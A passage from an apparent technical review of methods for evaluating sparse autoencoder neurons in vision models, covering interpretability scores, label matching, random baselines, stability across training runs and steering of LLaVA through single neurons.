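Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are also ambiguous. LLaVA may leave the relevant pattern out of its captions, or Gemma may describe the neuron badly or predict badly from a good description. With the smallest version of Gemma, the same SAE scored 0.20 instead of 0.35.

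### Checking AIS against people

Chiaburu and colleagues tested AIS in a survey of 21 people, of whom 16 gave usable answers. The participants did the same two tasks as Gemma, but saw the pictures instead of captions and used a three-point scale. They judged two neurons from an SAE trained on DINOv2's representations of bird photographs. One responded to tree branches and the other to water.

Each participant predicted activations on 20 images. The neuron wasn't active on six of these, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for them. For the other 14, they compared how well Gemma and the participants predicted the activations. The two were correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to very strong.

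The 14 data points are images, which is a bigger limitation than the sample size. The result suggests that Gemma and people find the same images easy, but validating AIS as a measure of interpretability would require showing that they find the same neurons easy, which is impossible with only two neurons. Gemma and people both did better on the water neuron (0.88 and 0.63) than on the branches neuron (0.66 and 0.51), which may explain some of the correlation. Both neurons also have obvious concepts, so the survey can't show whether AIS would correctly give a low score to a meaningless neuron.

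### Why MS and AIS disagree across SAEs

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three explained models and three image sets. They calculated average MS, average AIS and several other measures for each SAE, and concluded that established measures of interpretability don't correlate with one another or with AIS. The correlation between MS and AIS, calculated from their published averages, is −0.33. If the 27 SAEs were independent data points, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.63 to 0.05.

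The main problem is that the appendix uses the mistaken MS formula from the preprint by Pach and colleagues. This formula gives the correct MS multiplied by the average weight of a pair, which is roughly the square of the neuron's average normalised activation.

The published scores fit this mistaken formula. One SAE averages 0.0004 with DINOv2 as the reference encoder, far below the 0.0135 that Pach and colleagues found even for raw neurons. For DINOv2, the ratios between SAE types also barely change across the three image sets. The TopK SAEs score 44%, 44% and 41% as high as the densest type, and the sparsest type scores 18%, 17% and 17% as high. Such steady ratios would be surprising if the scores reflected how clear the neurons' concepts were, but they make sense if each score is mostly the product of how active the neurons are and how similar the images are to begin with.

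The change of reference encoder between models distorts the comparison further:

| Explained model | Reference encoder | Average MS, densest SAEs | Average AIS, densest SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | SigLIP | 0.090 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2 | Supervised ViT | 0.023 | 0.28 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.008 | 0.32 |

The SAEs for the supervised ViT have the highest MS and those for SigLIP the lowest, for every type of SAE and every image set. We would expect this order if SigLIP's embeddings were the most anisotropic of the three and DINOv2's the least. In the densest SAEs, the order for AIS is reversed, which produces a negative correlation between MS and AIS. The correlation could be negative even if, within every SAE, the neurons with higher MS also had higher AIS.

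Two of the three types of SAE are also unusually dense. The densest, which the paper calls "vanilla", uses more than 6,000 of its 12,288 neurons to reconstruct a vector of 384 or 768 numbers. The TopK SAEs have about 2,460 active neurons. The third type picks neurons one at a time until it has chosen 100. Results from these 27 SAEs are therefore weak evidence of how MS and AIS compare on SAEs like those that Pach and colleagues trained, which have 20 active neurons.

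The vanilla SAEs may not have learned their directions. The paper reports the highest cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in each SAE. For the vanilla type, it is 0.3146 on all three image sets for DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three for both the supervised ViT and SigLIP. SAEs trained on different data shouldn't match to four decimal places. Random directions would give about 0.29 and 0.21, so these decoders probably never changed from a shared random starting point. Yet their average AIS is 0.26, which isn't far below the 0.35 of the sparsest SAEs and is well above the 0.08 of the TopK ones. Raw DINOv2 neurons score 0.28 on the bird photographs, against 0.35 for the vanilla SAE. If the vanilla decoders are in fact untrained, a moderate AIS doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful directions.

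Some of the other measures had little chance of correlating with anything. For example, the share of neuron pairs that are ever active on the same image is 1.0000 for 23 of the 27 SAEs.

A better comparison would use the correct formula, a single reference encoder and individual neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated AIS for about 200 neurons in each SAE, so they could also compute MS for those neurons and correlate the two scores within each SAE. The agreement might still be modest, because a neuron that responds to stripes can score high on AIS and low on MS even if both scores are correct by their own definitions.

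### Scores that use labels

Filus and Pokuciński also describe two scores that need images or texts labelled with concepts. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) is based on how much a concept classifier's performance changes when particular neurons are removed or added. Removing a neuron that carries nearly all the information about parrots lowers performance a lot, whereas removing one of five neurons that share that information has little effect. Redundant neurons therefore lower FMS but raise TMS.

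The other score uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if a neuron's activations have the same distribution for parrots as for rulers, and reaches its maximum if the two distributions don't overlap.

The table compares these scores with the others, including the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which simulates the task of choosing between two new images.

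| Score | What it needs besides the neuron's activations | What raises it | Role of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS | A reference encoder | Activating images that look alike overall | Tested on 1,000 pairs of neurons with 71 people |
| TMS | The activations of all the SAE's other neurons | Activating images that share many other neurons | Not tested on people |
| AIS | A captioning model and a language model | A description that predicts where the neuron is active | Tested on 2 neurons with 16 people |
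| MIS | A measure of image similarity | Strongly activating images that differ visibly from weakly activating ones | Correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual neurons |
| FMS | Concept labels and a classifier | Information about a concept concentrated in few neurons | Enters through the labels |
| Jensen-Shannon score | Concept labels | Activations that differ clearly between concepts | Enters through the labels |

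Measures based on labels avoid the problem of anisotropy and can handle broad concepts. If every striped object has the label "striped", a stripes neuron can score well however different the objects look. But the result depends on which concepts have labels. If the only relevant label is "bridge", a neuron for arch bridges would look like an incomplete bridge detector, and a neuron for an unlabelled texture would appear to have no concept.

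## Do the neurons match concepts that people have labelled, and do they survive retraining?

A neuron whose top images all show birds may be responding to the branches they sit on, and it may stay inactive for many other pictures of birds. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) doesn't detect either problem. Klotz and colleagues instead compare neurons with labels that people have given to photographs. They then edit one feature of a photograph and check whether the activations of the corresponding neurons change.

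Neurons in trained SAEs do better on both tests than neurons in untrained ones. But the neurons an SAE learns depend partly on the random numbers that training starts from. In one SAE trained on CLIP, only half the neurons had a close counterpart in a second run.

### Split and absorbed concepts

An SAE can represent a concept well without having a neuron that matches its label. After feature splitting, an SAE might have separate neurons for the striped bellies of sparrows and the striped bellies of hawks, but none for striped bellies in general. After feature absorption, a "bird" neuron might stay inactive on owls because the SAE has a separate owl neuron. The top images for all these neurons would still look coherent, and those for the "bird" neuron would show only birds.

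### Matching neurons to labels

Klotz and colleagues used two labelled collections. CUB contains photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 types of object. They counted a neuron as active on an image if its activation was above zero, however weak, and measured how well its active images agreed with each label. Precision is the share of the neuron's active images that have the label, and recall is the share of the labelled images that activate the neuron. The F1 score combines the two:

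F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron's F1 score for a label is 1 only if the neuron is active on exactly the images with that label. One-to-one matching assigns each label the neuron with the highest F1. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) allows for a concept being split across several neurons by assigning each label a small group of neurons, which counts as active if any neuron in it is active.

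In the example below, four of eight photographs have the label "striped belly". A 1 means that the photograph has the label or activates the neuron.

| | Photographs 1 to 8 | F1 | F0.5, first choice | F0.5, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "striped belly" | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | | | |
| Neuron A (striped sparrow bellies) | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Neuron B (striped hawk bellies) | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
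| Neuron C (stripes anywhere) | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

One-to-one matching picks neuron C, with an F1 of 0.73. FBMP builds its group in steps:

1. It picks the neuron with the highest F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. This is neuron A, which is never active without the label.
2. It crosses photographs 1 and 2 off the label's list, because A covers them, and scores the neurons again on what remains, photographs 3 and 4. Neuron B now scores highest.
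3. It calculates the group's F1 on the full label. A and B together are active on photographs 1 to 5, which gives 0.89, up from 0.67 for A alone, so B stays.
4. It stops when another neuron would not raise F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

Precision gets more weight because a later neuron can make up for low recall, but nothing can undo a false activation.

Wide SAEs have an advantage in this kind of matching because, with more neurons to choose from, some will fit a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width. They also found that, in a Matryoshka SAE with 256 neurons trained on COCO, groups of up to ten neurons chosen in sequence with FBMP scored 0.34, while the ten neurons with the highest individual F1 scored only 0.08 as a group.

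Because any member can activate the group, FBMP can reunite a concept that an SAE has split into subtypes, as in the example, but not one that it has split into ingredients. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a "striped belly" attribute divided between a neuron for stripes and a neuron for the belly region. A group of those two would be active on every striped wing and every plain belly. To find striped bellies, both neurons would have to be active at once. (The formula they print for the overall score does join the neurons with AND, but their algorithm joins them with OR, and so does their test on edited photographs.)

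### Editing one attribute

A neuron can match a label without representing the labelled concept. If birds with spotted breasts mostly appeared in woodland, a woodland neuron would match "spotted breast" fairly well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor, Flux2, to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. In synCUB, the editor replaces one attribute of a bird with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one, and keeps the pose and background. In synCOCO, it removes one type of object from a scene, such as an umbrella or a car. The final synCUB collection contains 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes, and the final synCOCO collection contains 2,534 pairs covering 79 types of object.

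Some of the edits are faulty. People checked every synCOCO pair in the final collection, but for synCUB they checked only the 54% of pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged, and removed about 8% of those. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected 21% of a sample of flagged synCUB pairs and 11% of a sample of unflagged ones, so at least one synCUB pair in ten is probably faulty. Faulty pairs lower the scores of all SAEs, so they matter less when comparing SAEs with each other.

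The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures how the matched groups respond to the edits. A group that switches on counts as +1, and one that switches off counts as −1. The score is the average change for the attribute that the editor adds, minus the average change for the one it removes. Suppose the editor turns four solid breasts into spotted ones:

| Pair | "Spotted" group | "Solid" group | Contribution |
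|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off → on (+1) | on → off (−1) | 2 |
| 2 | off → on (+1) | on → on (0) | 1 |
| 3 | off → off (0) | on → off (−1) | 1 |
| 4 | on → on (0) | off → on (+1) | −1 |
| **Average (TAPAScore)** | | | **0.75** |

The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where the editor only removes things, so scores from the two collections aren't comparable. A group that is always active or never active scores 0.

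Klotz and colleagues also counted how often the group for an untouched attribute switched on or off. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They regard both figures as low, but one false reaction in five is a lot for neurons that are supposed to represent a single attribute. Faulty edits probably explain some of these reactions.

### Wider SAEs, better matches, weaker responses

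Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 neurons. Three types used a fixed K of 32, while the fourth, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each neuron. The table shows how the results on the bird photographs changed as the SAEs got wider.

| SAE type | CLIP, match with labels | CLIP, TAPAScore | DINOv2, match with labels | DINOv2, TAPAScore |
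|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 neurons | follows the match | peaks at 512 | fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows the match | peaks at 256 | best at the largest widths |
| TopK | peaks at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | rises up to 2,048 | peaks at 256 to 512, then falls less sharply |
| JumpReLU | rises up to 4,096 | roughly stable | rises up to 4,096 | peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

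On COCO with CLIP, the match with labels improved up to about 512 to 1,024 neurons and then levelled off. TAPAScore improved over the same range, but then fell for BatchTopK and TopK. For JumpReLU, it fell at 4,096 neurons. The Matryoshka SAE did best with 2,048 neurons, though its scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the decline on COCO was mild.

Wider SAEs tend to match labels better but respond worse to controlled edits. The pattern is clearest for TopK SAEs on CLIP, and Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2 are an exception.

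Part of the decline may come from the small training sets. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million, and on CUB the wider BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new images worse, which suggests overfitting. The limit of three neurons per group may matter too. With 256 neurons and K = 32, the average neuron is active on 12.5% of images, but with 4,096 neurons it is active on 0.8%. Three such neurons can be active on only a small share of the images with a common attribute, so the group would be inactive both before and after many of the edits. This would be a sign that the attribute is split across many neurons, not that the neurons represent the wrong thing.

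These widths are also small compared with those in other CLIP studies. The best widths in most of these tests correspond to expansion factors of about 1 or less. A factor of 4, where average MS peaks for CLIP's final projection, is at the wide end of the range. With 200 times as many training images, the best width on these tests could be much larger.

Klotz and colleagues also varied K in TopK SAEs with 1,024 neurons. The match with bird labels was best at K = 16 or 32 and got worse at 8, whereas MS kept rising as Pach and colleagues lowered K to 1. The results probably differ because an SAE with very few active neurons has to leave out parts of an image, which reduces its matches with labels but doesn't lower the MS of the neurons that remain.

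Klotz and colleagues trained supervised classifiers to predict the labels directly from the same vectors, and none of the SAEs came close to matching them. CLIP therefore contains much more information about these concepts than individual SAE neurons or small groups of them recover.

### What a fixed list of labels misses

A neuron with a clear meaning can still score badly if nobody has labelled its concept. In one SAE, the neuron that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label had four top images that all related to tennis, and one of them showed no ball. The neuron may represent tennis, but COCO has no label for the sport. Similarly, a group matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange plumage anywhere on the bird. Three of its four top images counted as errors because the orange was on the underparts.

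Rare concepts cause a different problem. None of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed that feature, probably because so few birds in CUB have it. Some labels are also wrong, including an obvious mistake about a bird's breast pattern.

Some SAE neurons match concepts that are unlikely to appear on any list of labelled concepts. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports SAE neurons in DINOv2 for the shadows of dogs, and for barbers but not their customers.

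Matching also leaves most neurons in a wide SAE unexamined. With 80 labels and at most three neurons for each, no more than 240 of 4,096 neurons can be matched. The result measures how well the SAE covers the labelled concepts, not whether a typical neuron has one meaning. A neuron can also match several labels, as one for "yellow" might match "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". Chiaburu and colleagues also call for evaluation against known concepts, but such evaluation can't fully replace a measure like MS, which scores nearly every neuron.

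### Untrained SAEs as a control

An SAE with random weights has learned nothing, so a good measure of interpretability should give it a low score. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Their measures included the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which uses labels and a classifier, and CKNNA, which measures whether images close together in CLIP's space stay close in the SAE's activations.

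| Measure | Does it separate trained SAEs from the controls? |
|---|---|
| MS, averaged over all neurons | Barely, on either collection |
| FMS | On COCO, but not on CUB |
| CKNNA | No, the untrained SAE scores higher than the trained ones |
| Match with labels | Yes, both controls score clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Yes, both controls score close to zero |

MS was therefore among the measures that failed. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that it was not originally meant to be averaged over a whole SAE, but most claims about how sparsity, width and architecture affect monosemanticity rely mainly on such averages.

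The failure with random activations probably depends on the images and the reference encoder. On ImageNet with DINOv2, neurons with random activations would score about 0.01 on average, far below those of a trained SAE. In CUB, every photograph shows a bird, so even random pairs look alike. An anisotropic reference encoder could also make random pairs in COCO appear similar.

The untrained SAE's result is more worrying. Like Benson and colleagues' frozen-decoder control on satellite data, it suggests that an SAE can get a fairly high MS because of how the model being explained arranges images, even if the SAE hasn't learned meaningful directions.

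### Random baselines in language models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran similar controls on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One control froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. Another froze the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma.

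| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a labelled concept with one neuron | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the detection column. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. On this test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of neurons scored above 0.7.

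Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their strongest-looking evidence comes from the soft-frozen SAE, which is a weak control because its neurons can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are close to right angles to it. The fully frozen SAEs can learn less, and they do noticeably worse on most measures, though not on detecting concepts.

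Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. Pach and colleagues got similar explained variance with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP, so their SAEs may also have missed many features. But the artificial features were independent of each other, and there were 32 for every dimension, so these recovery rates may not apply to CLIP.

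The only evidence on CLIP in Korznikov and colleagues' study is a visual comparison of the images that activate trained and random SAEs at four layers of a small CLIP model. Some trained neurons at layers 3 and 9 were clearer, while many at layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. They report no ratings or scores for these images, so their numerical results on real models cover only language models.

### Training the same SAE twice

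If an SAE uncovers concepts that the underlying model uses, two training runs that differ only in their random seed should find mostly the same directions. The neurons come out in a different order each time, so researchers pair each neuron in one SAE with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the neurons of SAEs from separate training runs on language models. They counted a neuron as shared between two runs if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In an SAE with about 32,000 neurons on Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of neurons were shared. With 131,000 neurons on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of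 a run's neurons appeared in none of the other eight.

The overlap fell with wider SAEs and higher K, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs overlapped less than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of text. After 5 million tokens, 2% of neurons closely matched one in the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was close to the reference's much earlier, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the neurons have settled.

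A neuron that appears in only one run can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose found that neurons shared between runs were easier to describe on average, but one unshared neuron responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its similarity to the neuron it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. Different runs may divide up the same information in different ways. Work by Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, supports this. They found that unstable neurons contribute little to reconstruction and that the subspaces these neurons occupy recur from run to run.

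Results for vision models vary widely. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each of the six models in their human study. They used a more lenient standard, counting a neuron as stable if its similarity to any neuron in the second SAE was above 0.5. The table also shows how well people could locate what the neurons respond to.

| Explained model | Stable neurons | Localizability, all neurons | Localizability, stable neurons only |
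|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.1% | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 64.6% | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 80.4% | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 71.0 | 69.8 |

CLIP's neurons are the least stable of the six models. A neuron's stability is also a poor guide to how well people understand it. DINOv2 has the most stable neurons but the lowest localizability, and CLIP's stable neurons were slightly harder to locate than its neurons overall.

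Averages are much more stable across training runs than individual neurons are, and average MS hardly varied across Jacquier and colleagues' repeated runs. A finding that one setting raises average MS can therefore hold up in a second run even if a particular koala neuron does not reappear. Anyone drawing conclusions from a single neuron should train the SAE again and look for its counterpart.

### Tying the directions to the data

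Fel and colleagues measured stability on DINOv2 as the average similarity between paired directions across four runs. For TopK SAEs it was only 0.54. The apparent conflict with the 83.7% that Colin and colleagues found may come from large differences between the SAEs. Fel and colleagues had about 200 of 2,000 neurons active at a time (K), while Colin and colleagues had 38 of 7,680, and the language-model results suggest that a higher K makes neurons less stable.

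An ordinary SAE can place a neuron's direction anywhere. Fel and colleagues proposed the Archetypal SAE, which builds each direction from real activation vectors. In the relaxed version, the directions are the rows of

D = WC + Λ

C contains 32,000 typical vectors, each the average of one cluster of training data. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of typical vectors. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the typical vectors (3, 2) and (1, 4) give (2.5, 2.5). Λ is a small correction of limited size. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

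| Method on DINOv2 | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex non-negative matrix factorization | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed Archetypal SAE is as stable as the older factorization method and reconstructs almost as well as TopK. But some of this stability may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' code outline, W starts as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each direction starts as one of the typical vectors. If all four runs used the same typical vectors, they started with identical directions, whereas ordinary SAEs start with different ones. Repeating the clustering for each run would show how much stability remains without the shared starting point.

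Stable directions also needn't be meaningful, since an SAE that always used the same random directions would be perfectly stable. Fel and colleagues therefore tested their SAEs on known concepts. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with one neuron for each object in the set. They then measured how accurately the best neuron for each object indicated whether it was present. For SigLIP, the average accuracy was 83% with TopK SAEs and 96% with relaxed Archetypal ones. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK SAEs did only moderately better than this baseline.

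The Archetypal SAE's lead is substantial, but the comparison used only 2,000 simple collages and SAEs with at most 20 neurons, far fewer than in the SAEs researchers train on CLIP. Fel and colleagues also did not test CLIP itself. Applying FBMP and TAPAScore to full-sized Archetypal SAEs on CLIP would show whether the advantage extends to ordinary photographs.

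## Does changing one neuron change what a multimodal model says?

A neuron can match a human label and reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, yet have no effect on what a model does with an image. Researchers test whether a neuron has an effect by steering, which means setting its activation to a chosen value. Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, by changing one SAE neuron. They could often make it mention something that wasn't in the picture or leave out something that was. But many neurons that represent a clear concept don't steer the model well, and the little evidence available suggests that the MonoSemanticity score (MS) hardly predicts which ones do.

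### An SAE between CLIP and the language model

LLaVA joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model, Vicuna, in three steps:

1. CLIP turns the picture into 576 patch tokens.
2. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts each patch token into a vector of the kind that Vicuna uses for words.
3. Vicuna processes these vectors together with the user's prompt and generates the answer.

Pach and colleagues insert an SAE between the first two steps. It is a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 neurons, trained on patch tokens from layer 22. The SAE encodes each patch token i into activations aᵢ, and the researchers then set the chosen neuron k to a value α and leave the other neurons as they are:

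âᵢⱼ = α if j = k, and aᵢⱼ otherwise

v̂ᵢ = Dâᵢ + b

The decoded vector v̂ᵢ replaces the original token, and LLaVA continues as usual. The weights of CLIP, the projector and Vicuna don't change.

Compared with the SAE's normal reconstruction, this adds (α − aᵢₖ) times the neuron's decoder direction to every patch. In the earlier three-neuron SAE, the picture of a cellphone and a ruler had the vector (3, 2) and activations of 3, 1 and 0. Setting the cellphone neuron to 0 gives (1.2, −0.4), which is what the SAE would produce for the ruler alone. Setting the parrot neuron to 5 instead gives (−2, 2). A negative α does more than remove a concept. Because SAE activations are normally zero or positive, it pushes the token to a side of the concept's direction that the SAE never uses.

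Replacing the tokens loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, even before any steering. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid this by keeping the original token and adding only the change caused by the chosen neuron. They multiply the neuron's existing activation by a factor, so they can't insert a concept where the neuron is inactive. Adding (α − aᵢₖ) times the neuron's direction to the original token would allow insertion and still avoid the reconstruction error.

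### Pencils, knives and laptops

Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. Without steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they raised the activation of a pencil neuron, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils. They did the same with titles for scientific articles, using neurons whose top images suggested polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows.

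One suppression test lowered the knife neuron below zero while LLaVA described a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. The description first changed the knives to wooden utensils and then left them out, but kept the board and the strawberries. Another test suppressed a laptop neuron for a photograph of a desk. The laptop became a computer monitor in the description and then disappeared, while the pencil holder stayed.

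### Comparison with difference-in-means

Difference-in-means steering (DiffMean) steers a model without an SAE. It finds a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation vector for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it. Pach and colleagues compared DiffMean with SAE steering on the concepts of 100 SAE neurons. To test insertion, they combined each concept with ten prompts, such as a request to invent a new holiday. To test suppression, they asked LLaVA to describe images that contained the concept and images unrelated to it. They used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to judge the answers.

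| | SAE neuron | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|
| **Insertion:** concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Prompt still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| **Suppression:** concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE leaves more of the remaining output intact than DiffMean does, although it does not produce the concept more often and removes it about equally often. When the SAE inserted the concept, LLaVA still followed the prompt 87% of the time, compared with 67% for DiffMean. In the suppression test, DiffMean failed on both criteria in about 31% of cases, compared with about 7% for the SAE.

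The suppression result is more convincing than the insertion result because the methods removed the concept equally often, yet DiffMean did much more damage. In the insertion test, DiffMean inserted the concept and disrupted the answer more often, which could simply mean that its intervention was stronger. A weaker intervention might have closed the gap. The insertion gap of 6.6 points is also less certain than 1,000 answers per method would suggest, since ten answers about the same concept are likely to succeed or fail together.

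On the AxBench benchmark (2025), even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform such baselines.

The LLaVA test favours the SAE in one respect, because every concept in it already had an SAE neuron. Someone who starts with a concept may find that no neuron represents it, whereas DiffMean needs only example images. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with the same design and gave each of its 65,536 neurons the best-matching name from a list. The neurons covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 28% of the 20,000 most common English words. The second figure probably understates the SAE's coverage, since many common words describe nothing visible and others went unused because a near-synonym matched better.

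### One-word answers

Pach and colleagues also asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word, before and after setting a neuron to 100. They then measured how similar the answer was, in CLIP's embedding space, to the 16 images that most activated the neuron. For reference, ImageNet pictures have an average similarity of 0.283 to their own class name and 0.185 to a random one.

| Input | Neurons steered | Without steering | With steering | Gain as a share of the reference range |
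|---|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 | 48% |
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 | 53% |

The gain on the white image is 0.047, which is 48% of the 0.098 range between the reference values. The paper mistakenly gives this share as 22%. That figure matches the increase relative to the unsteered score (0.047 divided by 0.212).

The effect of steering probably varies widely between neurons. On the white image, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 0.021 without steering to 0.036 with it, as it would if steering some neurons changed the answer completely and steering others had no effect. If steering each neuron either raised the similarity to 0.283 or left it at 0.212, about two-thirds of the neurons would have to raise it to give the observed average.

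The tested neurons may also be unusually effective. They were the first 1,000 in the SAE and, for the ImageNet images, the first ten. With the usual group sizes, the first 4,096 neurons of this Matryoshka SAE form a group that must reconstruct every token without the other neurons. The pencil neuron, number 39, is also in this group. Neurons in the last group, which contains more than half of the SAE's neurons, might steer the model less well.

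### Neurons that detect a concept but don't steer

Pach and colleagues report that changing a golden retriever neuron can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. They suggest that the SAE separates breeds more finely than the language model does, or that the language model isn't perfectly aligned with CLIP. They also report that some other neurons reliably detect a concept but have no clear effect on the output.

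One reason to expect such cases is that MS depends only on when a neuron is active, which the SAE's encoder determines, while steering uses only the neuron's decoder direction. Replacing the decoder with random directions and keeping the encoder would leave every neuron's MS unchanged, but steering would no longer work as intended. Reconstruction training links the encoder and decoder, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model will respond to the decoder direction. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder control is consistent with this explanation, since it harmed fact editing much more than concept detection.

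### Does a high MS predict good steering?

Pach and colleagues recommend MS as a way to choose neurons for steering, but their results don't show that high-scoring neurons steer better. The best evidence comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, who gave all 65,536 neurons in their SAE two scores:

- **Interpretability** is how closely the neuron's activations across many images follow CLIP's similarity between those images and the neuron's assigned name.
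- **Steerability** is the similarity between that name and LLaVA's one-word description of a white image when the neuron is set to a high value.

They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all neurons.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

About 49% of the interpretable neurons steer well, compared with 41% of the others. Interpretability and steerability are therefore almost independent, with a correlation of only about 0.08 when each is classed as high or low. Even this weak link may be partly artificial, because both scores use the name assigned to the neuron and a wrong name would tend to lower both. However, noise in the scores would make a real link look weaker.

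Kulkarni and colleagues stress that only 19% of the neurons are high on both scores, but this figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. Two unrelated scores would give 17% with the same cut-offs. The share rose to 29% when they instead counted a neuron as steerable if it scored above the average for CLIP's raw neurons (0.173). By that standard, 73% of all SAE neurons were steerable, although steering slightly better than an average raw neuron may not be useful.

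They use an interpretability score other than MS, but they also report how average MS changes when they keep only part of the SAE. For the next table, they kept the 30,000 neurons that were best by one score and added about 2,000 new neurons trained to represent named concepts.

| Neurons kept | Average MS | Average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All, with none added | 0.517 | 0.203 |
| Most interpretable | 0.566 | 0.220 |
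| Most steerable | 0.520 | 0.269 |

Choosing the most steerable neurons raises MS by only 0.003, while choosing the most interpretable ones raises it by 0.049. CLIP seems to be the reference encoder for these scores, which compresses differences in MS, but that affects both figures. MS and steerability therefore appear to be only weakly related in this SAE. A correlation across individual neurons would be better evidence, and Kulkarni and colleagues already have the SAE and both scores needed to compute it.

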